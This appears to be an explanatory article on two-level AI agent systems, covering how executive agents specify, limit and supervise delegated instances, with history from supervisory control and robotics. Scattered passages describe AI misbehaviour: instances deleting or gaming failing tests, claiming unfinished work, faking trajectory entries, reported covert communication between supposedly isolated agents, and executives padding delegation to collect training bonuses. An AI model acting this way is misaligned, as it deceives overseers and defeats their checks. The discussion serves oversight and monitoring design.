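# Two-level AI agent systems: an executive that designs bounded instances, steps out of their work and keeps watching

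## The two levels, and what stepping out of the loop means

A two-level AI agent system splits a job between two kinds of AI agent. The upper one, the *executive*, breaks the job into bounded tasks and starts a separate agent, an *instance*, for each. The instance chooses its own actions until it finishes its task or hits a limit. The executive does none of that work, but in the fuller versions of the design it watches while the instance works and can correct or stop it partway. Companies already sell similar systems. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), a survey that draws on 22 systems, found that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture, in which an agent acts for itself and can also hand work to subagents.

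### An agent and its loop

An agent is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that, as Weber points out, can only take in text and produce text. It interacts with the world through *tools*. The model writes a call, such as a request to run a shell command, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model as new text. The agent reads the result, reasons about the next step and makes another call, repeating this *execution loop* until it judges the task complete. The full record of its actions and their results is the *trajectory*.

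An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software has to supply the instruction, the history so far and the output of the tools each time. All of it must fit into the *context window*, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once. An agent repairing a failing test in a large program, for example, might open a dozen files, run the tests, read a few thousand lines of output, try a fix and run the tests again. Most of that text is useless an hour later but still takes up room. The resulting decline in the quality of the model's output is usually called context rot. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier systems whose main purpose was to prevent it by giving each subtask to an agent with its own window.

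The two roles have no standard names. The executive is also called an orchestrator, supervisor, lead agent, manager or main agent, and the instance is called a sub-agent, worker or executor. "Executor" is easily confused with "executive", though it refers to the opposite role. Some of the labels mark real differences. In what Weber calls a router-worker system, the upper agent only matches a request to one of several predefined tasks and calls the worker for it. In an orchestrator-worker system, it breaks the job down and writes the workers' prompts. In a planner-executor system, the workers also report back, and the planner revises its plan and delegates again. The executive belongs with the last two because it designs what the lower agent will do.

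### Delegate or finish

"Stepping back" sounds like a matter of temperament, but Ruan and colleagues give it an exact meaning. Let E be the set of *environment actions*, the ones that touch the outside world: shell commands, web operations, code edits. A general orchestrator has at least these actions available:

A ⊇ E ∪ {Delegate(·), Finish(y)}

It can run a command itself, hand a subtask to an instance, or end the job with the answer y. In their own system, AOrchestra, the upper agent has only two:

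A = {Delegate(Φ), Finish(y)}

Here Φ is the *specification*, the description from which the software builds an instance. In AOrchestra it consists of an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The executive fits the same four-part description, but its tool set contains Delegate and Finish and no environment tools. It therefore stays out of the work because it lacks the tools to do it, not because of an instruction in its prompt. A general orchestrator that still has a shell can go back to doing the work itself at any step, and probably will when a subtask is failing.

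At each step the executive picks an action. If it picks Delegate(Φ), the software starts an instance on the chosen model with only the chosen tools. The instance works only from the instruction and context in Φ. When it ends, it returns one observation, typically a short summary, the relevant files or references, and error messages or logs if something failed. The software adds this observation to the executive's state, and the executive picks its next action. One step of the executive can therefore cover a hundred steps of an instance. In the repair job, forty tool calls and several thousand lines of output might come back as a note that the test now passes and two files have changed.

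Ruan and colleagues also write down what the executive should maximise, which is the expected value of

1{success} − λ · cost

where the first term is 1 if the system meets the user's goal and 0 otherwise, and cost can cover tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls, delay or money. The weight λ fixes how much success is worth in those terms. Nothing in the formula rewards an executive for knowing what its instances are up to. By this standard, watching has to pay for itself by raising the chance of success more than it adds to the bill.

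### Choosing and watching

When AOrchestra's executive delegates, it stops both choosing actions and watching them until the instance returns. It has no step of its own between the Delegate call and the observation that answers it, and its action set includes no way to inspect or interrupt the instance's work. An executive could stop choosing actions and still watch, as a driving instructor in the passenger seat watches the road while the student drives.

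If one keeps the two apart, there are four arrangements worth naming.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the actions | What the executive sees | Can it interrupt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-on control | The executive, or the instance subject to the executive's approval of each action | Each action before it happens, and each result | Yes, before any action |
| Supervisory observation | The instance | All or part of the trajectory while the work goes on | Yes, though some actions have already happened |
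| Waiting for the result | The instance | The final report, files and errors | No; it can only delegate again afterwards |
| No executive | A single agent | Nothing, since there is no executive | No; only a person or a preset limit can stop the agent |

A real system can fit more than one row. An executive might require its approval for deletions but not for other actions, which puts it in the first row for deletions and the second for everything else.

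To get from the third row to the second, an executive needs verbs that AOrchestra doesn't provide: one to read an instance's trajectory so far, one to stop the instance, and probably one to send it a message. Delegate must also return immediately instead of blocking until the work is over, so that the executive gets a turn to check on the instance while it runs. These additions act only on the instance, so the executive still can't act on the environment directly. An executive that has all of them therefore still counts as stepped back in the formal sense, and it can design the work, leave the actions to the instance and keep watching.

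Commercial products in which a person fills the upper level seem to have skipped this middle row. Weber found that vendors use "copilot" for systems in which the user confirms each step, which is hands-on control, and the newer label "agent" for systems that do multi-step work while the user sees only the outcome. Weber's evidence comes mostly from vendors' documentation, which is often thin, so it is better evidence of what vendors promise with each label than of what users can see if they look.

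### Human supervisors and robot executives

Control engineers had worked on the middle row for decades before anyone applied it to language models. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict definition of *supervisory control*. Human operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it. The computer closes the control loop through sensors and effectors, which means it acts on new information without asking first. They also give a looser definition, in which the computer only turns the operator's command into detailed actions and gets no immediate feedback. An instance with its own execution loop fits the strict definition.

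The term comes from an analogy with a boss who gives staff general directives and receives summaries back. The report's settings include power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles. Its simplest case is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses the button that reopens the door.

Thomas Sheridan, who chaired the workshop, described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions:

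- **Plan**: decide what the computer should do, and when it should stop.
- **Teach** (the 1984 report has "instruct"): program that plan into the computer.
- **Monitor**: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene**: break into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or deal with a fault.
- **Learn**: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

The cycle contains loops of different lengths. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, intervention leads back to new instructions at longer ones, and learning feeds into planning at the longest. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, which is sensible because noticing that something is wrong is different from knowing what is wrong. AOrchestra's executive does the planning and teaching on Sheridan's list and can use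 returned results to plan the next task, but it does not monitor or intervene.

Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that a human supervisor can't be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with full access to them. Their structure makes this worse, since one supervisor may serve many low-level controllers at once. They wanted the system to supply all the information a decision needs "but no more", and to alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures.

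*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well Sheridan's cycle fits people who supervise AI. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflow. Sheridan's five functions became seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Monitor and Wait are separate stages, which looks a lot like the difference between the second and third rows of the table. The sample is small, and the researchers had shown participants Sheridan's cycle before they drew anything, so the resemblance to it is partly built in and the differences are more informative.

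In robotics, software took over the role of the upper level. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) gives a participant's account of the history. Until about 1985, most researchers built robots on a scheme called sense-plan-act, in which the robot builds a model of the world, computes a plan, and carries it out. The planner chose the actions in advance and did not monitor them as they were carried out, which is the one combination that the table leaves out. This worked badly because the world could change while the planner was still computing, and one step with an unexpected outcome left all the later steps running in the wrong situation. Gat reports that the symptom was called "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop.

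At least three groups then arrived independently at much the same remedy, and Gat traces the earliest description to James Firby's thesis of 1989. It has three layers, which run as separate processes:

- The *controller* runs fast feedback loops from sensors to motors, such as following a wall, with little or no memory.
- The *sequencer* selects which of these behaviours should run now, sets its parameters, and responds when the outcome is not the intended one.
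- The *deliberator* does the slow work such as planning. The robot may switch behaviours several times before one of its computations finishes.

Roboticists often call the middle layer the executive, as the wiki page *Three Level Architecture* does, so the word refers to a lower layer in robotics than it does for language models. An LLM executive does some of the work of both the top and middle layers, since it plans and decides what to start next.

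Gat's robot Alfred shows how the layers divided decisions. The controller turned right by itself when an obstacle was ahead on the left, but when one was dead ahead, it had no information favoring either side, so it did not turn and left the choice to the sequencer. Gat argues that designers can't build a controller that never fails, but they can aim for one that always detects its own failures, so that the layers above can recover. LLM systems apply the same idea through *escalation*, in which an instance asks the level above for help.

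NASA flew a descendant of this design, the Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its parts. Ground operators could send it goals instead of a timed list of commands, for instance to photograph certain asteroids over the next week and thrust 90 percent of the time. A planner turned the goals into high-level tasks, and a program called the Smart Executive broke the tasks down into commands. The executive treated a goal as a state to maintain over a period. If a device had to stay on for a set time and went off, the executive issued whatever commands would turn it on again. A separate program, Livingstone, monitored those commands and compared them with sensor readings and a model of the spacecraft to work out which state each component was in.

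The system escalated faults in steps. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, the executive first tried a simple repair, such as switching the camera off and on. If that failed, it asked the planner for a new plan, and if the problem was too serious, the software waited for help from Earth. In *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe the whole system as automating work that human mission operators normally do, including failure recovery. The operators were still involved, but one level above that work.

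They turned out to be needed there. Less than a day into the flight test, the software started the ion engine and failed to turn it off. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the experiment was paused from 18 May, with 70 percent of its objectives met, while the team traced the fault to a timing error between two parts of the program. The Remote Agent then made a new plan and flew the probe for six more hours on 21 May, which covered the remaining objectives. The laboratory that claimed complete success had run the test itself, against objectives its own team had set. The bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, which is more telling than the claim of success.

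### An AI in the supervisor's seat

Park and colleagues also found developers on Reddit describing how they hand some of their supervision to other agents, so some of this work is already moving from humans to AI in everyday programming.

One difference is that the lower level has more discretion. Sheridan's computers mostly carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas a coding agent, as Park and colleagues stress, decides for itself much of how to do the work. A supervisor who checks only that the agent is following instructions will miss much of what it decides.

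An engineer also has to build the means of watching. A control-room operator can hear an alarm while busy with something else, but an LLM computes only when software invokes it, so it can't notice an alarm between invocations. Another program has to decide when to invoke the executive and which part of the trajectory to show it. Whatever the executive reads then goes into the same context window in which it plans. If it reads everything its instances read, that window fills with the clutter from every instance, which delegation was supposed to keep out. The old rule about enough information and no more, which made work easier for human operators, is therefore closer to a hard constraint for an LLM executive.

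A human supervisor's advantage over a computer seemed clear in 1984, when Sheridan and Hennessy recorded the belief that, for most complex processes, a human was far better than any computer in non-routine circumstances. An executive LLM has no such inherent advantage over the LLM it supervises, and the same model can fill both roles. In that case, the executive's advantage has to come from its role. Its context is cleaner and includes the overall goal, and it reads a trajectory that it did not produce. That may well help, but a model is also likely to overlook in another's work the kind of mistake it makes in its own.

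Unlike a human operator, who remembers last week's shift, an LLM executive also needs a separate mechanism for learning, because supervising instances does not change its parameters. Ruan and colleagues either train the executive further on records of expert delegation or have another model read past trajectories, along with their results and costs, and rewrite the executive's instruction over several rounds.

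Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator who doubts the automation spends more time checking on it, and beyond some point prefers to do the job by hand. A general orchestrator can do the same, but an executive with only Delegate and Finish cannot. If it loses confidence in an instance, it can only write another specification or end the job.

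## Specifying an instance and making its limits hold

An executive that can't act on the environment itself has to rely on the specification to direct an instance. If it then waits for the result, as AOrchestra's executive does, the specification has to be right before the instance starts. An executive that keeps watching can still make corrections, but every question it settles beforehand saves it work.

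### What goes into a specification

Ruan and colleagues sort the four parts of AOrchestra's specification, Φ = (I, C, T, M), into two pairs. The instruction I and the context C form the instance's *working memory*, which covers what it has to achieve, what counts as success, and which facts it starts from. The tools T and the model M are its *capabilities*. An instance can fail if either pair is inadequate, for example if it can't run the tests or hasn't been told which test matters.

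*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PORCHESTRA, whose specification also has four parts, Φ = (g, C, Ω, B). Here g is the subgoal, C the context, Ω the set of tools, and B the *budget*, a limit on how many steps the instance can take. The budget replaces the model in the list because PORCHESTRA runs all its instances on one model. Ruan and colleagues also limit steps, but they set the limits themselves, at 50 steps for any instance and 10 attempts for the executive, whereas PORCHESTRA's executive can give a hard subtask more steps than an easy one.

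Putting the two lists together gives five parts.

| Part | What the executive settles in advance | What it would otherwise have to decide during the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The objective, what counts as done, and what lies outside the task | Whether the instance has wandered off, and whether its result is good enough |
| Context | Which earlier findings the instance starts from | Whether to supply a missing fact or let the instance rediscover it |
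| Tools | Which kinds of action are possible | Whether to allow each action |
| Model | How capable the instance is, and what each step costs | Whether to hand the subtask to a stronger or cheaper model |
| Budget | When the instance stops, even without success | When to give up |

The model and the budget together cap an instance's model costs. If a step never costs more than two cents, an instance with 50 steps can't spend more than a dollar on the model, however it uses those steps.

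Ruan and colleagues also compared models for the instances on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was the executive throughout. With instances running on DeepSeek-V3.2, the system answered 67.87% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.14 per task. With instances running on Gemini 3 Flash, it answered 80.00% correctly, at $0.79. Because the executive's objective weighs success against cost, Gemini 3 Flash is the better choice of the two only if a right answer is worth more than about $5.36, the extra $0.65 divided by the extra 12.13 percentage points. A higher cost did not guarantee higher accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most expensive choice, at $0.91, but reached only 71.52%.

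An executive cannot settle everything in advance. A tool can break, or the user can change the goal while an instance is working. Feng and colleagues call the result a *harness mismatch*, and PORCHESTRA lets the instance ask for new terms when it happens.

### Fixed roles or instances designed on demand

In many systems the executive picks from a list of *roles*, each with a ready-made prompt and set of tools, so it doesn't have to write everything from scratch. The roles in MetaGPT, an early multi-agent system for writing software, include a product manager and an architect. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code comes with two read-only roles, Explore and Plan, and a general-purpose one, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

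Ruan and colleagues object that a fixed list can't cover unforeseen subtasks and that people have to write and maintain it. They also criticise systems that treat an instance merely as a fresh context window, because this removes the clutter but gives the instance no specialised abilities. AOrchestra's executive instead composes the four parts anew for each subtask.

The case for fixed roles is that a team can examine them before they are needed. It can test a read-only role once and reuse it many times. A specification that an executive composes on the spot may combine an instruction, tools and a model that nobody has tried together. The AOrchestra experiments don't settle whether fixed roles or on-demand design is better. They varied the context, the instances' model, the executive's training and the software that runs the instances, but none compared on-demand design with a good list of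 roles while keeping everything else equal.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to investigate why parts of its infrastructure have failed. As a compromise, its executive, the Lead, writes a new question for each instance but takes the method from a registry of *skills*. A skill is a written procedure for one diagnostic check, with an owner, a version number and a stated scope. The Lead searches short descriptions of the skills, and the software loads a skill's full text only when it dispatches an instance, which keeps the catalogue out of every agent's context window. The instance receives one question, one skill, the relevant facts about the incident, and the tools that the skill requires. To change a skill, someone has to replay the new version on past incidents and get the skill owner's approval.

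For recurring work, it seems better to give each instance a tested method from a library and add the facts of the case. The same kinds of failure recur, so the method is worth writing down and testing, but the facts are new each time. A one-off job has no such library, so the executive has to design the instance itself.

### How much context to pass on

Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of context alone on 50 GAIA questions, keeping the instances' model, tools and system prompt the same. In some runs the instance received only its instruction, and in others it received the executive's entire context. In the remaining runs the executive selected and compressed what it judged relevant, which is how AOrchestra normally works.

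The paper reports average scores of 86% with no context, 84% with full context and 96% with curated context, but these don't match its results by difficulty level. Those results fit a sample of 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions, which would mean the system got 42 questions right with no context, 42 with full context and 46 with curated context. The averages should then be 84%, 84% and 92%. Curated context still scores highest, but by four questions out of 50, which could easily be luck.

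Ruan and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. An instance with no context lacks details that earlier steps found, while one with full context has to work through material irrelevant to its subtask. In the repair job, a second instance would need to know that the first one traced the failure to the date parser and that the obvious fix broke two other tests, but it wouldn't need the several thousand lines of test output behind those two facts.

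The more useful result may be that full context and no context tied in this small sample, although passing on everything seems safer because nothing can go missing. Curating the context also carries a risk, because an instance can't tell what the executive left out. If the user has forbidden changes to the database and the executive leaves that out, the instance has no reason to ask about it. The executive can easily reduce this risk by passing on file references along with a summary, so that the instance can look up what the summary omits.

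### What a brief has to contain

The best-known account of bad instructions is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). It describes Claude's Research feature as of June 2025, in which an executive sent several instances to search for information at the same time. The executive waited for each group to finish and couldn't steer the instances while they worked, so an instance given a vague instruction followed it to the end.

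In early versions of Anthropic's system, the executive wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One instance looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025, and all three were following their instructions. Anthropic concluded that every instance needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for its task. Each step in Diviner's plans also states the expected observation, so the executive can compare it with the result.

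A poor brief for one of those instances is the original:

> Research the semiconductor shortage.

An adequate one might read:

> Find out which kinds of chip the ten car makers on the attached list were short of between January and June 2025, and what reasons they gave. Other instances are covering the 2021 shortage and the chip makers' production plans, so leave both out. Work from the car makers' quarterly reports and their calls with investors. Use news articles only to find these. Return a table with one row per company, giving the kind of chip, the stated reason, the date and a link. If a company reported no shortage, say so, and mark separately any company whose reports you could not open. Most of the ten probably mentioned supply at least once, so if you find almost nothing, check your searches before concluding there was no shortage. Stop after 15 tool calls and return what you have.

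The second sentence prevents the duplication, and only the executive can write it, because the instances don't see each other's briefs. The separate mark for unreadable reports follows a rule in Diviner, where a query that times out or is refused counts as no evidence, while a valid query that finds nothing can count against a hypothesis. The brief leaves the instance to decide which search terms to use, which report to open first and what to do when a link is dead.

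Tool descriptions also guide an instance, as its brief does. An instance chooses between unfamiliar tools by reading their descriptions, and Anthropic found that a bad description could send it down a completely wrong path. The company had an agent try out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

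Deciding how much effort a task deserves was a separate problem. Early versions of the Research system started 50 instances for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic's remedy was to write rules into the prompts:

- A simple search for a fact gets one agent, with 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison gets two to four instances, with 10 to 15 calls each.
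- Complex research can get more than ten instances with clearly divided responsibilities.

Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for these rules. The post describes models that are more than a year old, so the exact numbers in the rules matter less than the mistakes that led to them.

EffGen, a framework for running agents on small language models, makes a similar decision in code. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, score each request q for complexity before any agent starts work:

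C(q) = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(q)

The five factors fᵢ are the length of the request (weight 0.15), the number of separate requirements (0.25), the number of fields of knowledge involved (0.20), the number of kinds of tool (0.20), and the depth of reasoning suggested by words such as "list" or "analyze" (0.20). The result lies between 0 and 10. One agent handles the whole request if it scores below 7, and the system splits it into subtasks if it scores 7 or more. Without this routing, average accuracy over 13 benchmarks fell by 3.6 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.9 points for one with 32 billion. The formula is crude, since a short question with none of these words can be very hard. But it doesn't rely on a model's judgment of how much work a request needs, which is what failed in the Research system.

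### Training an executive to delegate

The AOrchestra experiments suggest that performance depends heavily on how well the executive delegates. Ruan and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Flash as the instances' model but replaced the executive with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and the GAIA score fell from 80.00% to 56.97%. The instances were as capable as before, so the 23-point loss must come from how the executive instructed them and used their answers.

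They then fine-tuned the small model on 2,000 records of delegation by Gemini 3 Flash. Its *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved in a single try, rose to 68.48%. The paper gives this gain as 11.51%, meaning percentage points. The relative gain is about 20%, and it closes half the gap to the stronger executive. The average cost also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68 per task, and the trained executive made 56% more attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from better specifications, and the experiment can't separate the two.

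In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote only the executive's instruction, over five rounds of six trajectories each, to help the executive choose the right model for each subtask. Pass@1 rose 3.03 percentage points, from 72.12% to 75.15%, and the cost per task fell from $0.70 to $0.57, a reported relative cut of 18.5%. The accuracy gain amounts to five of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, so the saving is probably the more reliable result. Using Gemini 3 Flash for every instance was still more accurate but cost more.

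Fine-tuning teaches an executive to imitate expert records, while reinforcement learning lets it try things out and rewards what works. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small executive's average score over several benchmarks to 70.48, from 63.43 with fine-tuning alone.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the fullest public account of such training from a company is the one China's Moonshot AI has given for its model Kimi K2.5. The survey adds that outsiders can't fully reproduce the training from what Moonshot has published. Kimi's announcement says the model can direct up to 100 instances over up to 1,500 steps, without predefined roles.

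*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes a method that trains only the executive. At each stage the executive either uses a tool itself or starts a group of instances that run in parallel. The instances run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their results as observations from the environment. The method leaves the instances untrained partly because training both levels at once is unstable. The other reason is the problem of *credit assignment*. The final answer can be right even if some instances failed, or wrong even if some succeeded, so it is a poor basis for rewarding each of them.

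The report describes two ways in which the executive's training can go wrong. In *serial collapse*, the executive goes back to doing the whole job as a single agent. This could happen if its early attempts at delegation are clumsy, because working alone then earns more reward and the executive never gets the practice that would make delegation worthwhile. AOrchestra's executive can't fail in quite this way because it has no environment tools, but it could still hand the entire job to one instance.

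The obvious cure for serial collapse is a bonus for starting instances, but it invites *spurious parallelism*. The executive starts a crowd of instances to collect the bonus, without dividing the work in any meaningful way. The Kimi Team therefore added a second bonus for subtasks that instances complete. The full reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_parallel is the bonus for starting instances, r_finish the bonus for finished subtasks, and r_perf the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counts. This seems essential, because an executive could presumably earn both bonuses by handing out lots of trivial subtasks.

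The training also limits *critical steps*, a measure of how long the job takes when instances work side by side:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

For each stage t, this adds the executive's own steps, usually one, to those of the slowest instance. Suppose the executive starts three instances, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the executive and its instances took 63 in all. If the executive splits the longest subtask into two of 20 steps each, the count drops to 21. Adding ten instances that each take five steps without doing useful work would leave the count unchanged. The formula doesn't reward this kind of padding, but it doesn't penalise it either, contrary to the survey's description. The ten extra instances still cost money, and an executive that has learned to save critical steps has no incentive to avoid that expense.

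The Kimi Team gave the model tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading files on a large scale. They never told it to work in parallel, but left it to find out that delegation helped. They report that on wide searches the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and more accurate.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for executives, reports more mixed results. Of the models tested, K2.5 kept the most instances running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time over doing the same work in sequence. K2.5 seems to have learned to start instances better than it learned to divide work between them.

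All these methods except imitation learn from a result that arrives long after the decisions behind it. Feng and colleagues get an earlier signal from PORCHESTRA's requests for new terms. The executive's own model reads each request and judges whether the original specification was at fault. If a subgoal was ambiguous, the executive learns to write clearer ones, but a request that arose because the user changed the task doesn't count against it.

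### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

The sample brief above includes an instruction to stop after 15 tool calls. That limit holds only if the model keeps count and follows the instruction. If the software that runs the instance enforces the limit instead, it counts the calls itself and blocks any after the fifteenth.

The same choice arises for tools. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) describes a drug discovery system in which one kind of instance searches the literature and another runs simulations. A literature searcher should not start a docking simulation, which predicts how a molecule binds to a protein and uses a lot of expensive computing time. Cao and colleagues built *hard-coded tool filtering* to prevent this instead of relying on a prompt. In strict mode, which they use in production, the software removes every tool that doesn't belong to the instance's role. A permissive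 mode for debugging exposes the full set, so the protection also depends on nobody leaving that mode on.

Filtering the tool list works well when each tool does one narrow thing. A shell is a single entry on that list, but it can read files, delete them and often reach the internet. The effective limits on an instance with a shell are the permissions of the account it runs under and what its network connection allows.

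Diviner has checks at several of these levels, and the highest applies to the executive, the Lead. Before the Lead can dispatch an instance or call a tool, the software checks the request against the registry, the permissions and the remaining budget. The Lead can change its plan freely, but it cannot bypass this check. Because the executive writes the specifications, the limits on an instance would be no better than the executive's judgement if it could grant any tool and any number of steps.

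Below that, the software removes the tools known to change or publish anything before an instance sees its list. The list doesn't fully limit the instance, which may still look up another registered tool and add it for its own use. Ghosh and colleagues stress that registering a tool does not authorise its use. The services that hold the metrics and logs each check permissions again when they receive a query, and enforce their own limits on the rate of queries. These rate limits protect Meta's monitoring services, which engineers designed for use at human speed.

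Diviner's software also limits how many instances can run at once, how long each can run, and how often it can retry. When an investigation runs out of time, the system returns a partial assessment that lists what it didn't establish. This is a good way to enforce a time limit, because killing the work would throw away everything learned so far.

An instance's limits can also loosen after it starts. Claude Code's instances run in the background and ask the user for permission when they need it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that a permission granted for longer than a single call applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who means to help one instance may therefore loosen the limits on everything else in the session.

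Many designs also assume that instances can't influence one another. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, instances with the same parent have no shared memory or message channel, so each is meant to reason independently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a large scale. Leaving out a messaging tool isn't enough, because two instances can exchange messages through any place that both can read and write. An engineer who needs independent results, say from three instances checking the same claim, has to close off those places too.

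Some limits are also hard to enforce with software. An instance told to make a failing test pass could delete the test. The instruction can forbid this, and read-only test files can prevent it. But the instance could also write code that recognises the exact input in the test and returns the expected answer. That violates no permissions and stays within any budget, so somebody has to review the work to catch it.

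### Instances that start instances

An instance that has the Delegate tool can act as the executive of further instances one level down, and without a limit this can go on forever. *LCM* (2026), a paper on a system for managing what agents keep in context, describes the extreme case, in which each agent hands its entire task to an instance with an identical prompt and none of them ever does any work.

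The usual remedy is a cap on depth. EffGen, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* and Claude Code all set it at three levels by default, so the number looks more like a convention than a finding. Claude Code applies the cap by denying agents at the lowest permitted level the tool that starts instances.

A cap on depth does little to limit the total number of instances. If every agent starts five instances, three levels contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 of them. Some frameworks therefore also cap how many can run at once, at five by default in EffGen and 20 in Claude Code. When a Claude Code user resumes an old instance or splits off a subtask by hand, it counts toward the 20 but can start even when the cap has been reached. A setting called ultracode removes the cap. Anyone who needs a firm bound on cost also has to limit total steps or spending.

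A cap that is too low stops legitimate work. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes a system where programs can contain calls to an agent, points out that a complex task and an accidental infinite recursion can look the same from outside. The system tracks recursion depth and lets users cap it, but users who trust the model can leave the cap off.

LCM has no cap on depth. Before an instance can start another, it has to declare which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will still do itself. The agent at the top is exempt, and so are instances that only read and explore, because they can't start others. *LCM* claims that this guarantees that the chain ends, since each level must hand down strictly less than it received. The argument is sound if every hand-over shrinks the task by a meaningful amount. But a model writes the declaration, and an instance could keep "checking the final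 result" for itself and pass on everything else, level after level. A shared budget would end that chain even if none of the declarations meaningfully shrank the task.

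## What the executive can see, and how far to believe it

Limits can stop an instance from running forever or using tools it shouldn't have, but the executive needs other evidence to judge the quality of the work. It has six possible sources: the full trajectory, a summary of it by another model or program, the instance's own status report, changes in the environment, test results, and the finished product.

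An executive can rarely read everything its instances produce. Suppose it runs eight instances and each produces a trajectory of 150,000 tokens. Reading them all would take 1.2 million tokens, which would overflow even a million-token context window. If each instance sends a 1,500-token report instead, the executive reads 12,000 tokens, or 1% as much.

Those figures assume a single reading at the end. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor rereads the whole record after every message, the total amount it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. Even ten evenly spaced checks on one of the eight instances would take 15,000 + 30,000 + … + 150,000 = 825,000 tokens, or 6.6 million for all eight. Reading only the new messages each time keeps the total at 1.2 million, but the monitor then needs notes on what came before, or it will judge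 each message in isolation.

The costs in this table refer to the same eight instances.

| Source | Cost to read | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trajectory | 1.2 million tokens | Reasoning that the model didn't write down | An instance that can write to the record can fake entries |
| Summary by another model or program | 12,000 tokens, plus the cost of writing it | Whatever the writer judged unimportant | The writer can misread the record or smooth over a failure |
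| Status report | 12,000 tokens or fewer | Whatever the instance overlooked or didn't mention | The instance can claim work it didn't do, or lag behind its real progress |
| Changes in the environment | The size of the changes | Reading, searching and failed attempts that change nothing | A change can look like progress and still be wrong |
| Test results | A few lines per instance | Everything the tests don't cover | The instance can alter the tests or write code to fit them |
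| Finished product | The length of the product | How the instance made it | It can look complete when it isn't |

### An error that the short report hides

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. In one recorded run, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent 44 steps on a customer's claim for late deliveries. Near the end it refunded several orders, emailed the customer, and closed the task with a summary that begins "Handled ticket T-2248". The shop's software accepted each of these steps.

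The run failed anyway. A program that compares the shop's final state with the correct outcome found the required email missing or incomplete. The agent had sent an email to the right address, so the email must have left out something the task required.

An executive that read only the closing summary would have had no reason to look further. A list of the agent's actions wouldn't have helped either, because it records the email as a success. The executive would have had to open the email and compare it with the task. The full record did contain the evidence. When Canale and Soulis gave it to 13 models and told them that the run had failed, nine picked out that email as the step to change.

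### The full trajectory

The trajectory is the best evidence of what an instance did, because it records what the tools returned as well as what the instance claimed. But a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from a complete trajectory.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied *false success*, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might confirm a refund that isn't in the database. Advani had five models read customer-service trajectories from the benchmark τ²-bench and judge whether the agent had completed its task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of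 five prompts, even when given the full task specification.

The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of completion. Trajectories with phrases claiming completion got scores 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", whatever had happened. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the requests and tool outputs, the judges still did no better than 0.65.

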